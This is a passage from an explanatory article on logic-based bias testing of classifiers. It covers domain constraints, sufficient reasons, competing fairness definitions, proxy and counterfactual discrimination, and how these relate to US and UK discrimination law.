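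The arrow means "if … then", so C → Δ is true of every impossible instance and of every possible one that the classifier accepts. The first formula describes a possible person whom the classifier accepts, but who shares all unprotected features with another possible person whom it rejects. For the bonus rule, ∃M,F·(C ∧ ¬Δ) is ¬g, because the possible employees without a bonus are those who missed their goals. Everyone with a bonus met their goals, so there are no biased positives.

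The formula ∀X·(C ∧ Δ) is wrong for the unbiased positives because it treats impossible people as rejected. An employee can't be both male and female, so the formula is false for everyone, and the tester would conclude that every bonus depends on sex.

The position of C matters when C links protected and unprotected features. In the college example, suppose again that only people from rich hometowns can afford to apply twice. The constraint is then f ∨ r, where F means a first application, and it rules out 8 of the 32 instances.

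| Method | Decisions reported as biased |
|---|---|
| ignore the constraint | 12 of 32 |
| quantify first, then discard impossible applicants | 7 of 24 |
| put the constraint inside the quantifier | 2 of 24 |

The second method still reports five repeat applicants from rich hometowns because it compares them with repeat applicants from elsewhere, who don't exist. The remaining two decisions concern first-time applicants who failed the exam but have good grades and work experience.

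To get a percentage, the tester divides the count by the number of instances that satisfy C or, if the count is weighted, by their total probability. With the earlier probabilities for the admission example, the two biased decisions have a combined weight of 0.02 and the possible instances 0.84, which gives about 2.4 percent. But discarding the impossible applicants also raises the share of first-time applicants from 80 to about 95 percent. If 80 percent is the true share, the tester has to choose new weights.

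With constraints, deleting protected literals from a CNF of Δ is no longer enough. The tester must delete them from a CNF of C → Δ, which may be much longer. OBDDs make this easier, since a program can combine the diagrams for C and Δ in polynomial time if both use the same variable order. A tester who only needs a yes-or-no answer can keep the two-copy query and require each copy's input to satisfy C.

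### Where the constraints come from

The tester can write down encoding constraints from the data format, but constraints about the world take more judgement. For example, the Adult income dataset records both a person's sex and whether they are a "husband" or a "wife", so changing only a husband's sex produces a record of a female husband.

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. The researchers took 100 random test cases from a program that changes only sex and checked by hand what would happen if the related features changed too. The program raised a false alarm in 20.4 percent of the cases without real bias and missed 27.5 percent of the cases with it. In one false alarm, a model predicted a high income for a male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week, but a low income when the program changed only his sex. When "husband" also became "wife", the prediction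 stayed high. These error rates depend on the researchers' judgement of what should change along with sex. When 17 students made such changes, they disagreed about which features should change, for example over whether the country of origin could.

*Fairness Invariants* (2026) automates the adjustment by updating the unprotected features that depend on the protected one. The adjusted test differs from the constrained formulas. If only men can be husbands, it compares a husband with a wife, whereas the constrained formulas detect no bias in the decision on him because he has no counterpart.

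Software can also look for constraints in the data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted rules such as "if married and male, then husband", keeping only those without exceptions in the training data. They found an average of about 2,100 rules per dataset, which were about 99 percent accurate on data held back from the search. That is accurate enough for shortening explanations, but a tester who treats every rule as a hard constraint may exclude real people, because with so many rules even rare exceptions accumulate.

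Constraints that exclude too many feature combinations can hide bias. If no man in a company's records has ever taken parental leave, a program might infer that men can't take it. The test would then have no men to compare with the women who did. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) states that its two-copy search can prove that no biased pair exists only if the search is exhaustive and its constraints match the real ones exactly. Constraints that exclude too few combinations cause false alarms.

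### Reasons that take constraints into account

Even better constraints can't expose the bias in Δ = a, because no pair of possible people reveals it. Cooper and Bousdira therefore examine a decision's sufficient reasons instead of comparing pairs of people. Without constraints, a decision is unbiased by the pair criterion exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected feature, but with constraints the two criteria can disagree.

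The idea of a reason under constraints predates their work. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) treats a classifier as undefined on impossible instances, so a sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision only for possible people. Gorji and Rubin prove that these reasons are exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons of C → Δ, so existing programs can compute them.

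Gorji and Rubin give the example of a company that shortlists graduates by the courses they took. The company interviews a candidate who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Without constraints, the only reason for this decision includes all three facts. But the university requires anyone who takes artificial intelligence to take probability, so under this constraint the reason shrinks to "took artificial intelligence and not logic". If probability were a protected feature, the constraint would have removed it from the reason. Gorji and Rubin show that every reason found without constraints contains a reason under constraints, which is the same or shorter.

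Constraints can also add reasons that seem irrelevant. For Δ = a, the positive decision for a person with b and ¬c′ has two reasons, {a} and {b, ¬c′}. The second contains no protected feature, so a tester who accepted any reason would still judge the classifier unbiased.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give a way to discard the second reason. They compare reasons by their coverage, which is the set of possible people who have all the characteristics listed. If one reason covers everyone another covers and more, they drop the narrower one, leaving only the widest reasons. In the example, {a} covers both people with a positive decision and {b, ¬c′} covers only one of them, so only {a} remains.

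This rule can remove many reasons. Suppose a college records 20 module results, along with a feature for having passed at least 10 modules, and admits exactly the students who have that feature. A student who passed all 20 has 184,756 reasons that list 10 modules each. The summary feature is also a reason and covers all of them, so it is the only widest reason.

Preferring wide reasons is a choice. Gorji and Rubin analysed a model that predicts recovery after a head injury, and found two reasons for its prediction on one patient. One is that the patient is in the first of seven age groups, and the other is that the patient is in neither of the last two. Both also include the same two clinical findings. The first reason is shorter, but the second covers more patients. Gorji and Rubin reported both because they saw no basis for choosing between them, whereas Cooper and Amgoud's rule keeps only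 the second.

### Three definitions of a fair classifier

Cooper and Bousdira call a widest reason fair if it contains no protected feature. They compare three requirements for a whole classifier:

- Constrained unawareness: any two possible people who agree on all unprotected features get the same decision.
- Existential fairness: every decision has at least one fair widest reason.
- Universal fairness: all the widest reasons for every decision are fair.

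Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness. Neither implication works in reverse, as the working-from-home rule and an adoption example show.

The working-from-home rule satisfies constrained unawareness but fails existential fairness. When the company refuses a part-time woman who took both periods of leave, the only widest reason is that she is a woman and works part-time. "Part-time, with leave before and after" also guarantees the refusal, but it covers fewer people, since the company also refuses part-time women who took no leave. Three of the rule's 11 possible decisions have no fair widest reason, and all three concern part-timers who took leave.

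In the adoption example, an agency considers whether the child shares a race with the first parent (S₁), whether the child shares a race with the second parent (S₂), and whether the parents share a race with each other (S). Cooper and Bousdira protect only S, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples, and they assume that the agency may legitimately match parents to the child. If any two of the features are true, all three people share a race and the third feature is also true, so only five of the eight combinations can occur. The table compares three rules.

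| S₁ | S₂ | S | (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s) | s₁ ∧ s₂ | s₁ ∨ s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reject | reject | reject |
| yes | no | no | reject | reject | approve |
| no | yes | no | reject | reject | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve | reject | reject |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |

The rule (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s) approves exactly the same-race couples. It fails all three requirements, because the cases in the top row and the fourth row differ only in S. Its decision on the family in the last row still passes the plain test, because changing S there gives an impossible family that the formula also approves. By Cooper and Bousdira's standard, however, the decision is unfair, because the only widest reason for the approval is {s}.

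The rule s₁ ∧ s₂ requires both parents to match the child. Every decision has a fair widest reason, such as "the child and the first parent are of different races". But {¬s} is also a widest reason for every rejection of a mixed-race couple, because the rule rejects all of them. The rule is therefore existentially fair but not universally fair. The rule s₁ ∨ s₂, which requires at least one parent to match, satisfies all three requirements.

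### When the three definitions agree

Cooper and Bousdira prove that the three requirements are equivalent if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. Constraints may still hold among the protected features, as in the bonus example, or among the unprotected ones, as in the sick-leave example. It is enough to show that constrained unawareness implies universal fairness:

1. Take any possible person x and any widest reason T for the decision on x. Let S be the unprotected part of T.
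2. Take any other possible person y who has all the characteristics in S.
3. Form a third person z with the unprotected features of y and the protected features of x. No constraint links the two groups of features, so z is possible.
4. By constrained unawareness, z gets the same decision as y. Since z has everything in T, z also gets the same decision as x.
5. So x and y get the same decision, which means that S alone guarantees it. T has no unnecessary parts, so T equals S and contains no protected feature.

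The proof fails at step 3 in the working-from-home example. Let x be the part-time woman who took both periods of leave and y a part-time man who took leave only before the birth. Then z would be a part-time woman who took leave only before the birth, which company policy doesn't allow.

A weaker condition is enough for constrained unawareness to imply existential fairness. Cooper and Bousdira call constraints loose if, whenever a possible person's unprotected features together determine one of their protected values, that value also determines all of their unprotected features. The tester can check this before seeing any classifier. The condition also applies to individuals. If it holds for one person and no possible counterpart gets a different decision, the decision on that person has a fair widest reason.

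In the college example with the constraint f ∨ r, only repeat applicants reveal their hometown, so the tester needs to examine the reasons for only eight of the 24 possible decisions. One of the eight is unfair. A repeat applicant who failed the exam is admitted because of good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. "Good grades, work experience and a repeat application" also guarantees admission, but it is narrower than the reason that names the hometown. Three of the 24 decisions are therefore unfair by the reasons standard, compared with two by the constrained formulas.

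### How hard the three requirements are to check

Checking constrained unawareness is coNP-complete, as it is without constraints. One call to a SAT solver can decide the question if the tester can write both the classifier and C as Boolean formulas.

Checking reasons is harder because the question alternates between "there is" and "for all". A decision is existentially fair if there is a set S of the person's unprotected characteristics that meets two conditions. S must guarantee the decision for all possible people who share it, and for every rival set T that contains a protected feature, there must be a possible person who shows that T is not a wider reason. Each further alternation moves a problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, where NP and coNP form the first level. The subscripts in the table give the level. Σ means the question starts with "there is", and Π means it starts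 with "for all".

| Requirement | One decision | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| constrained unawareness | coNP | coNP-complete |
| existential fairness | Σ₃ᴾ | Π₄ᴾ |
| universal fairness | Π₃ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |

The entries for existential and universal fairness are upper limits, and Cooper and Bousdira leave open whether these problems are among the hardest at their levels. Existential fairness of a whole classifier has the highest limit because "for every person" adds a layer in front of "there is a fair reason". Universal fairness already starts with "for all", so adding "for every person" creates no new layer.

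Some of this difficulty exists without constraints. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows that one sufficiency check is enough to determine whether a feature appears in every reason for a decision. Deciding whether it appears in at least one reason is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for classifiers in DNF, but takes only polynomial time for decision trees.

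Solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) accept questions with several layers of quantifiers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that these solvers have improved in recent years, but Cooper and Bousdira concede that the complexity makes their definitions difficult to apply. A tester can save work by running the SAT query first. If it finds a biased pair, the classifier fails all three requirements. If it finds none and the constraints are loose, the classifier is existentially fair. Only the remaining cases need a QBF solver.

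A tester can also look for reasons that hold within a sample of real people instead of among all possible people. Cooper and Amgoud show that this takes polynomial time, even if the tester can run the classifier but not inspect it. But a reason that holds for everyone in the sample may fail for someone outside it. They give the example of a program that explains "mammal" by "milks its young" and "not a mammal" by "lays eggs", because its sample contains no platypus.

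### Some fair reason, or only fair reasons

The adoption rule s₁ ∧ s₂ is a good reason to require universal fairness and not just existential fairness. An agency that uses this rule rejects every mixed-race couple, but it can give each of them a fair reason, like the bank that refused the unemployed woman. The agency could have used s₁ ∨ s₂ instead, which satisfies the universal standard.

The argument for the existential standard is that the universal one can forbid too much. Suppose a school serves dinner to boarders, and all its girls board while all its boys are day pupils. Being a girl guarantees dinner just as boarding does, and both reasons cover the same pupils. The rule therefore fails universal fairness if sex is protected. So does every other rule based on these two features, except serving everyone or serving no one. Existential fairness allows the dinner rule because "this pupil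 boards" is a fair reason.

However, much worse rules also satisfy existential fairness. Suppose a lender approves all men and rejects all women, and its files record each applicant's title as Mr or Ms. "The applicant's title is Ms" covers the same people as "the applicant is a woman", so every rejection has a fair widest reason. If some women are recorded as Mrs instead, "Ms" covers only some of the women, and the rejections count as unfair even though the lender's policy is the same.

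With only two titles, the school and the lender have the same logical structure. In both, a protected feature and an unprotected one always agree, and the decision follows them. Any test that uses only the formula, the constraints and the list of protected features must give both the same result. A tester who wants to allow the dinners and condemn the loans has to say that title is a stand-in for sex and that boarding is a legitimate reason for dinner. The tester can express this by protecting title and leaving boarding unprotected.

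## Choosing the protected features, and what a passed test leaves open

The result of a bias test depends on which features the tester protects, as in the examples of the lender's titles and the school's boarders. Protecting one more feature can make an unbiased decision biased, but never the reverse, because the test then compares each person with more people. If the tester protects every feature, every decision is biased unless the classifier makes the same decision for everyone.

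### Biased decisions and unequal rates

Suppose a lender decides by postcode alone and approves everyone who lives in a certain area. Ninety of its 100 applicants from group A live in that area, as do 10 of its 100 applicants from group B. If L means living there, the lender's formula is Δ = l.

If group is the only protected feature, no decision is biased, because group isn't in the formula. The lender still approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. If the tester also protects L, the same 200 decisions are all biased, because each could be reversed by changing that applicant's protected features.

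The opposite can happen when a college reverses its rule for one group, as in the earlier exam example. Suppose it accepts an applicant when exactly one of "good grades" (G) and "group A" (A) is true:

Δ = (g ∧ ¬a) ∨ (¬g ∧ a)

Half of each group has good grades, so the college accepts the 50 people in group A with poor grades and the 50 people in group B with good grades. Changing anyone's group would reverse the college's decision about them.

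| Rule | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Biased decisions, with group protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| postcode only | 90% | 10% | none |
| exactly one of g and a | 50% | 50% | all |

Dependence on a protected feature and disparity between groups are therefore logically independent. A classifier can also have both, like the admission classifier with hometown protected, or neither, like one that admits everyone who passes an exam, when half of each group passes.

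If no decision is biased, any difference in acceptance rates between groups must come from differences in their unprotected features. A tester who finds a large gap after a passed test should therefore look for proxies among those features.

### What counts as a proxy

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveyed the definitions in use and concluded that there is no single clear one. Some definitions depend on statistical association, some on cause and effect, and some on the decision-maker's intentions.

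*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses the difference between proxy capacity, which is how a feature relates to the protected one, and proxy use, which is how much the feature drives the predictions. In the lending example, postcode has high capacity, because 90 of the 100 people in the accepted area belong to group A. The lender also uses it. If the lender recorded postcodes but ignored them, postcode would still have capacity but no use. The formula shows whether a classifier uses L, which it does exactly when ∀L·Δ and ∃L·Δ differ, but it can't show capacity, because that depends on who lives where.

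The simplest way to deal with proxies is to use judgement to list them, then add them to the protected set. Cooper and Bousdira suggest adding "on maternity leave" when sex is protected and "of the same race as" someone when race is protected. Other proxies are less obvious. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a single feature, such as the name on a CV, can reveal gender, but so can a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history, even if no single website in it is a strong proxy.

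It is also unclear how strongly a feature must be associated with a protected one to count as a proxy. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), practitioners often rate proxies as low, medium or high, but nobody knows where to set thresholds that suit all demographic groups.

Protecting a long list of features can make a classifier less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns from 20 years of loans that people in one postcode often default. If that postcode is also associated with racial origin, it is both a proxy for that origin and a real predictor of default. Removing it would probably make the predictions worse, but keeping it would harm people of that origin.

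### Removing a feature can strengthen its proxies

A developer can make any model pass the test by training it without the protected feature. But if past decisions depended on that feature, the new model may reproduce part of that dependence through a proxy that those decisions never used. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination.

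In their example, clerks set interest rates according to salary and race:

rate = base − salary − race

Race has a positive value for white applicants and a negative one for others. The clerks ignore the applicant's zip code, but wealthier zip codes have more white residents. A standard regression that receives all three features recovers the clerks' formula. If the developer removes race, the regression learns

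rate = base − salary − r × zip code

where r is the correlation between zip code and race. This formula assumes that all features are on the same scale and that salary is unrelated to the other two. The weight on the zip code was zero and is now r.

Suppose r is 0.8, the two racial groups are equally large, and race is +1 or −1. The clerks charged non-white applicants 2 points more at the same salary. The new model charges them 1.28 points more on average (2r²), so 64 percent of the gap remains. It also charges two people of the same race and salary different rates if they live in different places, which the clerks never did. Yet the new model passes the test that the clerks fail when only race is protected.

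Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model with race as an input and then averaging its output over the races in the population. In the example, this gives base − salary − a constant, so the zip code has no influence. The averaged model passes the test for the same reason majority prediction does.

They compared this method with several others, using logistic regression on the Compas, German credit and Adult datasets. To make the racial bias in Compas clearer, they first removed 500 records of African Americans who had not reoffended. On all three, averaging removed the influence of the protected feature and roughly preserved the influence of the features most correlated with it. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps between the groups' rates of positive predictions, but they either used the protected feature or changed the influence of its proxies.

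Averaging has no effect on proxies that the original decision-makers already used. If the clerks had set rates by salary and zip code, the trained model would give race no weight, so averaging over race would not change the zip code's influence. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting such a feature before using it. For example, if racial discrimination has affected salaries, the bank would first estimate what each salary would have been without the discrimination.

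A tester who measures only how strongly a model responds to the protected feature will miss induced discrimination. Maughan and Near (2020) acknowledge this problem with their own measure in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*. In a network they trained on Adult, predictions were on average more sensitive to "relationship" than to any of the other 13 features they measured. They suggest "relationship", which includes values such as "husband", may be acting as a proxy for gender.

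### Protecting everything downstream

Cooper and Bousdira look for a rule to replace the list of proxies. One candidate protects every feature that a logical constraint links to a protected one, but they consider this too strong. Anyone on maternity leave must be employed, so the rule would protect employment, and a lender that considered whether applicants had a job would fail the test.

They propose using a causal graph instead, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The tester then

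1. marks the protected features
2. follows the arrows and marks every feature they lead to, directly or through other features
3. runs the bias test with all the marked features protected

A classifier that passes the test satisfies what Cooper and Bousdira call fairness through causal independence. In the lending example, if group membership influences where people live, postcode counts as a protected feature under the rule, and every decision is biased.

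This rule can also protect too much, and employment is again an example. Cooper and Bousdira leave it unprotected because sex doesn't constrain who can have a job. But sex may still influence who gets one. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which a prejudiced employer makes a person's employment depend on their group. The graph then has an arrow from group to employment, so the causal rule protects employment.

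Kusner and colleagues warn that in many problems, few or no recorded features are free of such influence. In their study of law school applicants, they assume that race and sex affect both the entrance exam score and earlier grades. Every recorded feature is then protected, so a classifier passes only if it accepts everyone or no one.

The rule can also protect too little, because it follows arrows only from cause to effect. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect, so a classifier could use it and still pass. Kusner and colleagues recommend adding the causes of protected features to the protected set.

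### Exempting legitimate influences

Some effects of a protected feature may be acceptable grounds for a decision. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate than men.

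In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department a resolving variable if people accept the way sex influences it as non-discriminatory. To apply this to the bias test, a tester stops following the arrows at each resolving variable. Department and any feature that sex influences only through department then stay unprotected. The tester still protects any feature that sex also influences by another route.

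Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points, a sceptical viewpoint and a benevolent one. A sceptic objects to every influence of the protected feature unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent tester allows every influence unless it passes through a listed proxy. If nobody has classified a feature, only the sceptic protects it.

Data alone can't show whether an influence is acceptable, or even whether it exists. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, two causal graphs can produce identical data though the best predictor discriminates in only one of them. The tester therefore needs assumptions about causes. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice of exemptions to experts in each field.

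An exemption can also hide discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues object that methods that allow exemptions put no limit on how much influence can pass through an exempt feature. If a bank persuades its tester that postcode is a legitimate sign of risk, it can give postcode any weight and still pass. Some US banks denied people loans because they lived in certain areas, a practice known as redlining.

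Some causal definitions have the opposite problem. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* notes that the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues could count a hiring model as discriminating through applicants' university major even if the major hardly affects their chances. The bias test could do the same if major is a protected feature, unless the tester also counts the biased decisions.

### Counterfactual fairness

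The bias test changes a stored value and leaves the rest of the record as it was. For a person who had really belonged to another group, other things might have been different too, such as their school, job or address. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if its output for each person would have had the same distribution in that case. Calculating this takes three steps:

1. Use the person's record to estimate their background characteristics, which the protected feature doesn't influence.
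2. Change the protected feature.
3. Use the causal model to recalculate everything the protected feature influences, then run the predictor on the new record.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose U is a driver's aggressiveness, A is 1 for that race and 0 for others, and X is a score for how much the driver likes red cars, with

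X = U + 2A

The insurer doesn't observe U. Take a driver with A = 1 and U = 2, so X = 4, and compare two rules for adding a surcharge.

| | Surcharge if X ≥ 3 | Surcharge if X − 2A ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| driver as recorded (A = 1, X = 4) | surcharge | no surcharge |
| only the stored race changed (A = 0, X = 4) | surcharge | surcharge |
| race and its effects changed (A = 0, X = 2) | no surcharge | no surcharge |

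The rule X ≥ 3 passes the bias test because it ignores race, but it is not counterfactually fair. This driver pays more only because people of their race like red cars. The rule X − 2A ≥ 3 uses race and so fails the bias test, but it is counterfactually fair because X − 2A equals U. Kusner and colleagues prove that, for linear regression in this example, a model trained on X alone is not counterfactually fair and a model trained on both X and A is. A tester who protected both race and the preference for red cars would reject both rules.

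Including race doesn't always help. Kusner and colleagues show that an ordinary regression on both features is no longer counterfactually fair if race also affects the recorded outcome, for instance because of past discrimination.

Kilbertus and colleagues use a similar correction for proxies. In their linear example, a proxy P influences another feature X with strength β, and the predictor is λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting P to a different value leaves the output unchanged when λ₁ = −λ₂β. The predictor therefore needs P as an input to cancel P's indirect effect through X.

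Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from the entrance exam score and earlier grades. They built two fair predictors. One estimates a hidden quantity called "knowledge", which they assume is independent of race and sex. The other uses the part of each score that race and sex don't predict.

| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
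|---|---|
| all features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| without race and sex | 0.894 |
| fair, using the unexplained part of each score | 0.918 |
| fair, using estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

To check fairness, they changed each student's race or sex in the causal model and generated new scores. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, though less for the model without race and sex. Changing sex had little effect because sex only weakly influenced the scores. This check assumes that the causal model is true. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, even with experimental data on every variable.

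The rule that accepts an applicant when exactly one of g and a is true shows how much can depend on these assumptions. If group has no effect on grades, changing an applicant's group reverses the decision, so the rule is counterfactually unfair to everyone. Now suppose instead that half of each group has a hidden trait that leads to good grades in group B and poor grades in group A, and that people without the trait get the opposite grades. Half of each group still has good grades, so the data look the same, but the rule now accepts exactly the people with the trait. Changing someone's group would also change their grades, the decision would stay the same, and the rule would be counterfactually fair. The second case is far-fetched, but no amount of data on grades and groups could rule it out.

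Researchers dispute whether the definition adds anything to a comparison of acceptance rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm accepts the groups at equal rates, and that any algorithm with equal rates needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that any predictor with equal rates is unfair under some causal model that fits the data. The example above supports Silva, since the acceptance rates are 50 percent in both stories but the rule is fair in only one.

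### Finding proxies in the reasons for a decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for proxies in the sufficient reasons for a decision, taking into account constraints, which they call background knowledge. A reason is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it doesn't include the protected feature but all the real people it covers have the same protected value. They count a decision as biased if each of its reasons either includes the protected feature or is such a factor.

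Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on the German credit data, reduced to ten yes-or-no features, with gender protected. A single-layer neural network classifies applicants as good or bad risks, and an SMT solver computes the reasons for its decisions. The data contain no woman who is single and wants a car loan, so they treat that combination as impossible.

The network classifies Yahya, a male applicant, as a good risk. The reason Sonna and Grastien report is his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose (a car) and marital status (single). The reason does not include gender, so the decision is unbiased by the ordinary test. But under the constraint, any single applicant who wants a car loan must be a man. The reason therefore covers only men, and Sonna and Grastien classify the decision as biased.

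They then ask, as a separate question, whether the decision is fair. Their notion of fairness depends on aptitude, a quality that matters for the task and is independent of group but may show up differently in each group's records. A mapping pairs each reason for one group with a counterpart for the other. Yahya's counterpart is a woman with the same age, savings and loan duration who is not single. The network classifies her as a good risk too, so Sonna and Grastien conclude that the decision on Yahya is fair. They add that a fair decision may sometimes have to use the protected feature or its proxies, as the fair rule does in the car insurance example.

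The demonstration has several weaknesses. The definition of a biased decision covers all of the decision's reasons, but the paper gives only one for Yahya. The paper also considers Hawa, a woman who has all five characteristics in Yahya's reason and is classified as a good risk. If Hawa is a possible applicant, the reason doesn't cover only men, and the finding of proxy discrimination no longer holds. If she isn't, the paper explains a decision about someone its own constraint excludes. The fairness result depends on the mapping, and the paper assumes without evidence that a single man and a woman who isn't single have equal aptitude. Sonna and Grastien leave larger studies to future work.

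The method also detects only perfect proxies. In the lending example, 10 people from group B live in the accepted area, so living there doesn't prove that someone belongs to group A. The reason "lives in the accepted area" therefore covers both groups, and the method would find no proxy discrimination even though the approval rate is 90 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B.

### Predicting the protected feature from changed records

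A statistical method can detect imperfect proxies. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) combine three programs. The first is the model under test, which never receives the protected feature. For each person the model rejects, a second program changes the other features until the model accepts. A third program, trained to predict the protected feature from the others, then classifies the changed record. If it classifies a rejected woman's changed record as a man's, the researchers count a "flip".

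They tested seven ordinary types of model and three designed to reduce bias, and generated 100 changed records for each rejection. One dataset is a version of Adult without gender, age, race, marital status or any feature clearly correlated with them. The Crime records describe places instead of people, and their protected feature is the race with the most recorded crimes. The third column gives the probability that the predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns give the range of flips across the seven ordinary models.

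| Dataset | Protected feature | Predictor's ranking score | Flips in the disadvantaged group | Flips in the advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 0.94 | 77–81% | 7–10% |
| Adult, reduced | gender | 0.79 | 37–95% | 3–19% |
| Crime | race | 0.99 | 78–85% | 4–8% |
| German | gender | 0.71 | 0–71% | 29–39% |

In the Adult dataset, about four in five of the changed records for women looked like men's, while fewer than one in ten of the changed records for men looked like women's. Removing the correlated features didn't solve the problem, because the six remaining features together still predicted gender fairly well. Removing them also lowered the accuracy of one of the best models from 87.0 to 83.8 percent.

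The German results are weak evidence because the test set had only 100 people, and the gender predictor was right for 69 percent of them, which is also the share of men in the data.

The results can also depend on how the second program searches. For the table, it created artificial records, but it can instead pick real ones from the dataset. For one of the bias-reducing models on Adult, the difference in flips between women and men was 8 percentage points with artificial records and 54 with real ones.

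A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model uses a feature improperly. Suppose a lender considers only income, and men in the data earn more than women. A rejected woman would need a higher income to get the loan, and the gender predictor may classify her as a man at that income. The lender would have a high flip rate for women even if income were a good measure of who can repay.

Cornacchia and colleagues also rank the likely proxies by how strongly a change in each correlates with a change in the predicted gender. On the reduced Adult data, the strongest were weekly working hours (a correlation of 0.57), years of education (0.54) and having a clerical job (−0.52). Many lenders would call hours and education legitimate grounds for a decision. If the tester protects them anyway, a model can pass only by ignoring two of its six remaining features.

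## What a biased decision shows in discrimination law

A biased decision depends on a protected feature, but it is not necessarily unlawful. Judges similarly ask whether the protected feature caused the decision, but they also apply conditions that no formula contains. A classifier can also break the law without making any biased decisions.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Discrimination law in the US and Europe has two main categories. One covers treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. This is called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Europe. The other covers rules that look neutral but put one group at a particular disadvantage. This is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in Europe.

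The bias test addresses only the first category. The lender that decides by postcode passes the test if group is the only protected feature, but a disparate-impact claim would start from the two groups' unequal approval rates. The claimant would not have to prove intent, but the lender could defend itself by justifying the rule, a defence called business necessity in US employment cases (Potomac Law, *Disparate Impact Under Fire*). The European Court of Human Rights also accepts statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination, according to *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*.

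### "But for" causation in Bostock

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against an individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on employers who had fired people for being gay or transgender, Justice Gorsuch explained that an outcome happens "because of" sex if it would not have happened but for the person's sex. To test this, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". When there is only one protected feature, this test is almost exactly the definition of a biased decision.

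An employer who fires someone because of sex is still liable if the decision had other causes too. Gorsuch gives the example of an employer who fires any woman he discovers is a Yankees fan. The rule for firing is w ∧ y, where w means being a woman and y means supporting the Yankees. A fired woman's sex is a but-for cause even though she would also have kept her job if she had supported another team.

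Equal treatment of groups does not excuse a biased decision either. An employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine may treat the sexes equally overall, but is still liable to both. The earlier college rule that reverses the effect of good grades for group A has the same structure.

An accurate statistic does not excuse a discriminatory decision either. In a 1978 case that Gorsuch discusses, an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The employer lost, even though the statistic was correct, because any individual woman might die as early as a man. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes a similar ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against using gender to set insurance premiums, although gender helps to predict claims.

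The legal test and the bias test can disagree when there are several protected features. Suppose an employer rejects everyone who is Black or a woman. A Black woman would still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different. If the legal test is read literally as changing "one thing at a time", neither her race nor her sex is a but-for cause of the rejection. The decision is still biased under the joint bias test, because changing both features together reverses it.

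Suppose an employer rejects anyone who is a woman or lacks a licence, and the applicant is a woman without one. Both tests clear the employer. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII so that an employee in such a case can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if it was not a but-for cause. This standard is close to Ignatiev and colleagues' universal fairness, so a tester should report any sufficient reason that contains a protected feature, even when the decision is unbiased. People who sue for race discrimination under Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 must still prove but-for causation, according to the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*.

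### Pensionable age in James v Eastleigh

In the 1980s, Eastleigh Borough Council in England let people of pensionable age swim free. The state pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay 75p while his wife got in free. He sued for sex discrimination, and in 1990 the House of Lords ruled in his favour by three votes to two.

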